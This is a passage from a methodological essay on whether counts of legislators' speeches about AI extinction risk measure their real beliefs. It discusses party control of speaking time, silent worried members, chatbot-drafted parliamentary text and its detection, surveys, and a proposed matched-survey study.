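The count doubles although nobody has changed their mind. In the first year it misses 60 of the 80 worried members. Inferring more belief from more talk means assuming that *s* and *u* stayed the same, and both can change quickly.

### Why members might say it more

News can prompt members to speak without telling them anything new. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Evan Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent, and noted that influential figures had said similar things for years. Geoffrey Hinton had estimated 10 to 20 percent. The news gave members who had long agreed with Hinton an occasion to say so, and reporters also asked members who had no opinion for comment.

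Bernie Sanders is an unusually clear example of a legislator who had a new reason to mention superintelligence but did not change his position. According to the news site Common Dreams, he responded to Jacob Coxon's warning by saying "that is why" he would soon introduce a ban on superintelligence, but he had announced the ban five days before Coxon's post.

Some members speak mainly to get attention for a subject. In the transcript from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), Raja Krishnamoorthi said after his clip from *The Matrix* that the nightmare scenario "should be a wake-up call for Congress". A member who wants to alert colleagues has good reason to pick the most frightening example, whether or not they think it is the most likely.

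Others repeat a witness. At the same hearing, Jill Tokuda cited Mark Beall's testimony when she called superintelligence an existential threat. In his written testimony, Beall (2025) says that Nobel laureates "speak in unison of existential risk". The idea therefore passed from scientists to an advocate's statement and then to a member's question. Tokuda may well believe it, but her sentence is better evidence of what she had read than of what she believes.

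García Martínez reports that emails from constituents made superintelligence more salient to British MPs, and that MPs found it easier to get involved once colleagues they trusted had done so. These influences could make members more worried, or just make worried members more willing to speak, and a count can't show which.

### Parties decide who speaks

Proksch and Slapin argue in *The Politics of Parliamentary Debate* that members use speeches mainly to tell voters and other politicians where they stand, not to win over opponents. Speaking time is scarce, and parties influence who gets it. Party leaders want a single message and control who delivers it when elections are mostly a choice between parties, but they give members more freedom when candidates need to win votes for themselves.

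Germany is an example of the first kind. In 2011, the president of the Bundestag gave speaking time to two members of the governing parties who opposed the government's euro policy. Party leaders unanimously criticized the decision, even those who shared the rebels' position, according to Cambridge Blog's *The Politics of Parliamentary Debate* (2015). Dissidents are more likely to speak in Britain and the European Parliament than in Germany, according to a summary of related research on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects.

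The speeches are therefore a selected sample of members' opinions. Proksch and Slapin (2012), in *Institutional Foundations of Legislative Speech*, conclude that in some systems backbenchers get less time the more they disagree with their leaders, so that speeches "do not reflect true party cohesion". If a tenth of a German party and a tenth of a British party feared superintelligence, and their leaders didn't want them to say so, the British record would probably contain more warnings. If the leaders took up the subject themselves, the German record could contain more, because the speakers they chose would repeat the warning on behalf of colleagues who didn't believe it.

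The selection of speakers also changes over time. Bäck, Baumann and colleagues (2019), in *The Unequal Distribution of Speaking Time in Parliamentary-Party Groups*, studied six European parliaments and found that leaders let fewer members speak as an election approaches. The number of members who mention extinction could fall before an election for that reason alone.

Another, more ordinary reason for silence is that members specialize, which van Kleef, Mickler and Otjes take into account in *The partisan foundations of parliamentary speech*. A party with 50 members may send its technology spokesperson to every debate on AI. The other 49 may agree with the speech, disagree with it, or never have thought about the subject.

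### Worried members who stay silent

The best evidence on legislators' silence comes from research on climate change. For *How Members of Parliament understand and respond to climate change*, Willis (2018) interviewed 14 current and former British MPs in 2016. Half had some record of activity on climate change, and half had little or none. To protect their identities, Willis blended the interviews into four characters but kept the MPs' own words.

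One of these characters, "David", speaks about climate change at every opportunity, thinks colleagues see him as a "freak", and calls speaking out a "career-limiting move". He also makes his language "much, much less extreme" to win people over. "Paul" cares about the subject but avoids naming it because he considers the term toxic. He once argued for better public transport without mentioning carbon emissions because he expected colleagues to roll their eyes if he did. A keyword count would pick up David's concern but not Paul's. David suspected that some colleagues avoided the subject because it was too frightening to think about, and the same could easily be true of extinction.

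Members can later become more open about views they already held. Rebecca Willis and Steve Westlake interviewed 15 MPs for a follow-up study of the years 2018 to 2023. According to Lancaster University's *Lancaster research shows UK politicians shifting from ‘stealth’ to ‘pragmatism’*, politicians moved from cautious support for climate action "by stealth" to open support. If climate talk rose over those years, some of the rise would therefore have come from members who already cared.

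The comparison with AI is limited because Willis didn't approach known climate sceptics, and because the scientific consensus on climate change is much stronger than any consensus on extinction from AI. Members who are silent about AI extinction risk are probably less likely to privately believe in it than silent members were to believe in climate change. Roe warned in *What Washington Says About AGI* that summarizing politicians' beliefs is "inherently subjective and noisy", and that applies even to members who have spoken.

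### The case for counting speech

Speech still has advantages as evidence. It is public, dated and attributed to a named member, who has to explain why if they take it back. Opponents can quote it years later. As Proksch and Slapin point out, parliaments also publish speeches even when they don't publish how each member voted. Members can express far more in a speech than in a vote, where they can only choose yes, no or abstain.

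If warning about extinction invites ridicule, some worried members will stay quiet, but those who speak are more believable because few will give the warning without meaning it. In the formula, *u* is then close to zero, and the number of members who give the warning is a reasonable minimum for the number who are worried. Once the warning becomes popular, *u* rises and the count becomes less reliable as a minimum. Brad Sherman's comparison of engineered intelligence with nuclear weapons in 2007 is therefore better evidence of personal conviction than most of the posts members wrote in September 2026.

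A count of speeches also directly measures how a parliament spends its time. When peers debate a moratorium on superintelligence, a minister has to prepare an answer and officials have to brief the minister, even if nobody in the room expects superintelligence. Insincere speeches therefore matter as much as sincere ones in a study of what legislatures focus on.

### Text that a chatbot wrote

Some of the words in these records now come from language models. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, looked for them in Swedish motions and British written statements. (They sometimes call the British texts motions too, but these are statements from ministers.)

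They first took 1,400 texts in each language from 2014 to 2020, had a model summarize each one, and had a model write a new text from the summary alone. They then trained a classifier to tell the two versions apart by their words and pairs of words:

score = starting value + sum of (weight of each word or pair × how often it occurs)

A score of zero or more means the classifier labels the text as machine-written. Using "United Kingdom" makes that label more likely and using "UK" makes it less likely, though one word seldom decides the result. Suvanto and colleagues applied the classifier to whole texts and then to single paragraphs.

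| Share of texts flagged | Before ChatGPT | Latest period |
|---|---|---|
| British statements, whole text | 0.1% (2021) | 2.1% (early 2026) |
| British statements, at least one paragraph | 2.4% (2021) | 15.5% (early 2026) |
| Swedish motions, whole text | 0.03% (2021–22) | 6.5% (2025–26) |
| Swedish motions, at least one paragraph | 1.0% (2021–22) | 9.4% (2025–26) |

People almost certainly wrote all the texts from before ChatGPT, so the flags in that column are errors. If the paragraph detector wrongly flags the same share today and misses no machine-written text, the corrected figures are about 13 percent for Britain and 8.5 percent for Sweden. They would be higher if it misses some machine-written text, and lower if people who read a lot of chatbot prose have started to write like it. None of the texts disclosed the use of AI. Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help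 write parliamentary motions* (2026) reports no significant difference between parties.

In the United States, Decker ran the Congressional Record since January 2023 through Pangram, a commercial detector. It classified about 3 percent of floor speeches and 26 percent of Extensions of Remarks as largely AI-written. A count that includes the Extensions therefore contains far more machine prose than one limited to the floor. (Decker also reported that staff carry the habit from office to office, but withdrew this after finding a statistical error.)

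Originality.ai, which sells a competing detector, has published higher figures using its own product. In *Likely AI Language Surged Across the Congressional Record*, Gillham (2026), who founded and runs the company, classified 8.4 percent of floor remarks in 2025 and 12.2 percent in 2026, up to 17 August, as likely AI. The figures cover all 21,388 eligible remarks of more than 100 words, but the current version of the study gives no results for speeches from before ChatGPT, so readers can't tell how often the detector wrongly flags a human speech.

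Even a modest error rate would matter. If the detector caught all machine-written remarks but also flagged 5 percent of human ones, the true figures would be about 3.6 and 7.6 percent. AI use would then be much less common than Gillham reports, but it would have more than doubled, whereas the reported figures rose by less than half.

Drafting speeches with AI can spread stock phrases. The Labour MP Mike Reader told PoliticsHome that ChatGPT tends to start parliamentary speeches with "I rise to speak". PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Divided Over Whether They Should Use AI To Do Their Jobs* counted the phrase 601 times in roughly the first eight months of 2025, compared with 131 in the same months of 2024 and 227 in 2023. An election interrupted the 2024 sittings, so 2023 is the fairer comparison, and the count more than doubled from that year.

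The same could happen to "existential risk". Suppose members give 1,000 speeches about AI, 30 of which would have contained the phrase anyway. If chatbots draft 120 of the others and add the phrase to one in ten, the count rises from 30 to 42, or by 40 percent, even though the members who gave those 12 extra speeches never asked for the phrase. Chatbots might also write "artificial general intelligence" where a member would have said "AGI", just as they tend to write "United Kingdom" instead of "UK". Searches for the full phrase would then find more speeches even if members raised the subject no more often.

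Nobody seems to have measured this effect on AGI or extinction terms. Suvanto and colleagues searched their texts for "ai" and the names of chatbots, but only to check whether anyone had disclosed using a chatbot. A good test would apply their rewriting method to speeches about AI from before ChatGPT. A researcher could have models summarize and rewrite the speeches, then count how often "existential" or "extinction" appears in a new version but not in the original.

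Staff wrote speeches for members long before chatbots did, and a member who reads out a text takes responsibility for it whoever wrote it. But hundreds of offices now use the same few models, so similar wording is weaker evidence that members agree. AI drafting can also affect measures of opinion. Decker found that AI-written text was more socially progressive within both parties, by about 30 percent of the gap between the parties, but suspects that this comes from the models' style and the kinds of text members use them for.

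Chatbots also make written contributions easier to produce. According to The Spectator's *Parliament’s artificial scrutiny* (2026), written questions in the British Parliament doubled between 2024 and 2025, and Commons clerks blamed AI. The 2024 election must explain some of the rise. Still, a written question about superintelligence is weaker evidence of concern if it takes seconds to draft, whereas a speech takes up limited time in the chamber.

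### Surveys, bills and votes

Surveys can show directly whether opinions changed. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to about 500 local elected officials in 2022 and again in 2023. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 percent, far more than chance would explain in samples of that size. So at least some American politicians became more pessimistic in the months around ChatGPT's release, rather than just talking about AI more. But these were county, city and township officials, and the question wasn't about AGI or extinction.

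National legislators answer surveys too. In Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), 44 percent of British MPs felt optimistic about AI, and 23 percent felt they understood its implications. This YouGov poll sampled just over 100 MPs, according to Carter's *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI*. A sample of that size has a margin of error of up to 9 points either way, so a rise in worried MPs from 10 to 15 percent could easily go unnoticed. Surveys on Capitol Hill have asked about regulation instead. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) describes one in which 57 percent of congressional aides wanted a combination of federal and state rules.

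A confidential survey can also ask for a probability, which speeches rarely contain. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 111 American national security practitioners, some with experience in Congress, estimated the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median was 33 percent, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent. A keyword count could record someone who says 15 percent and someone who says 75 percent identically, as mentioning loss of control. The respondents weren't a random sample, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, supported the survey.

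Members explain in interviews why they keep quiet, but they face pressure there too. Willis already knew most of the MPs from her work with an environmental think tank and presented herself as a collaborator, so some may have sounded more concerned than they were.

Sponsoring a bill commits a member to a specific remedy. lgonza describes an amendment on AI emergencies that treats superintelligence as a national security threat. Its co-sponsors are 11 MPs from three parties, including John McDonnell and Sir Desmond Swayne, who come from opposite ends of British politics, so party loyalty can't explain their agreement. But both had also signed ControlAI's campaign statement, and adding a name takes much less effort than writing a bill.

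Members can also work on a bill without speaking about it in the chamber. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a report that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were privately negotiating an AI safety bill, largely because of Coxon's resignation. A count of that month's speeches could miss all three senators.

Nearly all members vote, but parties control votes even more tightly than speeches. A vote also covers the whole bill, so members who voted for the defence act that set up the Pentagon's AGI committee may have cared only about soldiers' pay. A vote can also be nearly unanimous on a subject that members hardly discuss. Only five MPs voted against Britain's Climate Change Act in 2008, yet a former minister in Willis's study remembered the bill as something "going on in the background".

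### Matching each member's words and views

No published study seems to have compared members' private views on AGI or extinction with their own public records. Researchers could start by confidentially surveying every member of several parliaments, asking for the probability that AI causes human extinction by a certain date and how large a risk the member would accept. The second question matters because one member may find a 1 percent risk intolerable while another may accept 5 percent for the sake of medical cures and economic growth. Researchers should also ask who filled in the survey, since busy members may leave it to their staff.

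A separate organization would then match the answers to each member's speeches, written questions, bills and votes for the year before and the year after. It would publish only totals, because readers could identify a member from their speeches. The matched data would show how many worried members speak (*s*) and how many unworried members do (*u*).

With those two figures, researchers could treat speech as an imperfect test for worry and apply the Rogan-Gladen formula, with *s* as the sensitivity and 1 − *u* as the specificity. In the first year of the invented chamber, 9 percent of members give the warning, *s* is 25 percent and *u* is 5 percent:

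share worried = (0.09 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.25 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.04 ÷ 0.20 = 0.20

That gives the correct figure of 20 percent, or 80 of the 400 members. But applying the same rates to the second year, when 18 percent give the warning, would produce 65 percent instead of 20. Researchers therefore have to repeat the survey after events like those of September 2026, when members' willingness to speak is likely to change.

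The study would also need to survey many members. If a survey found 20 worried members and five of them had spoken, the estimate of *s* would be 25 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 9 to 49 percent. Combining several parliaments would narrow the interval, provided the researchers allow for differences in party control.

The survey itself might prompt members to speak. To check this, researchers could survey a random half of the members in spring and the rest in autumn, then compare how often each group mentioned the risk between the two surveys. They could also interview recently retired members, who no longer need to please a party leader or keep a seat. Six of Willis's 14 interviewees had already left Parliament.
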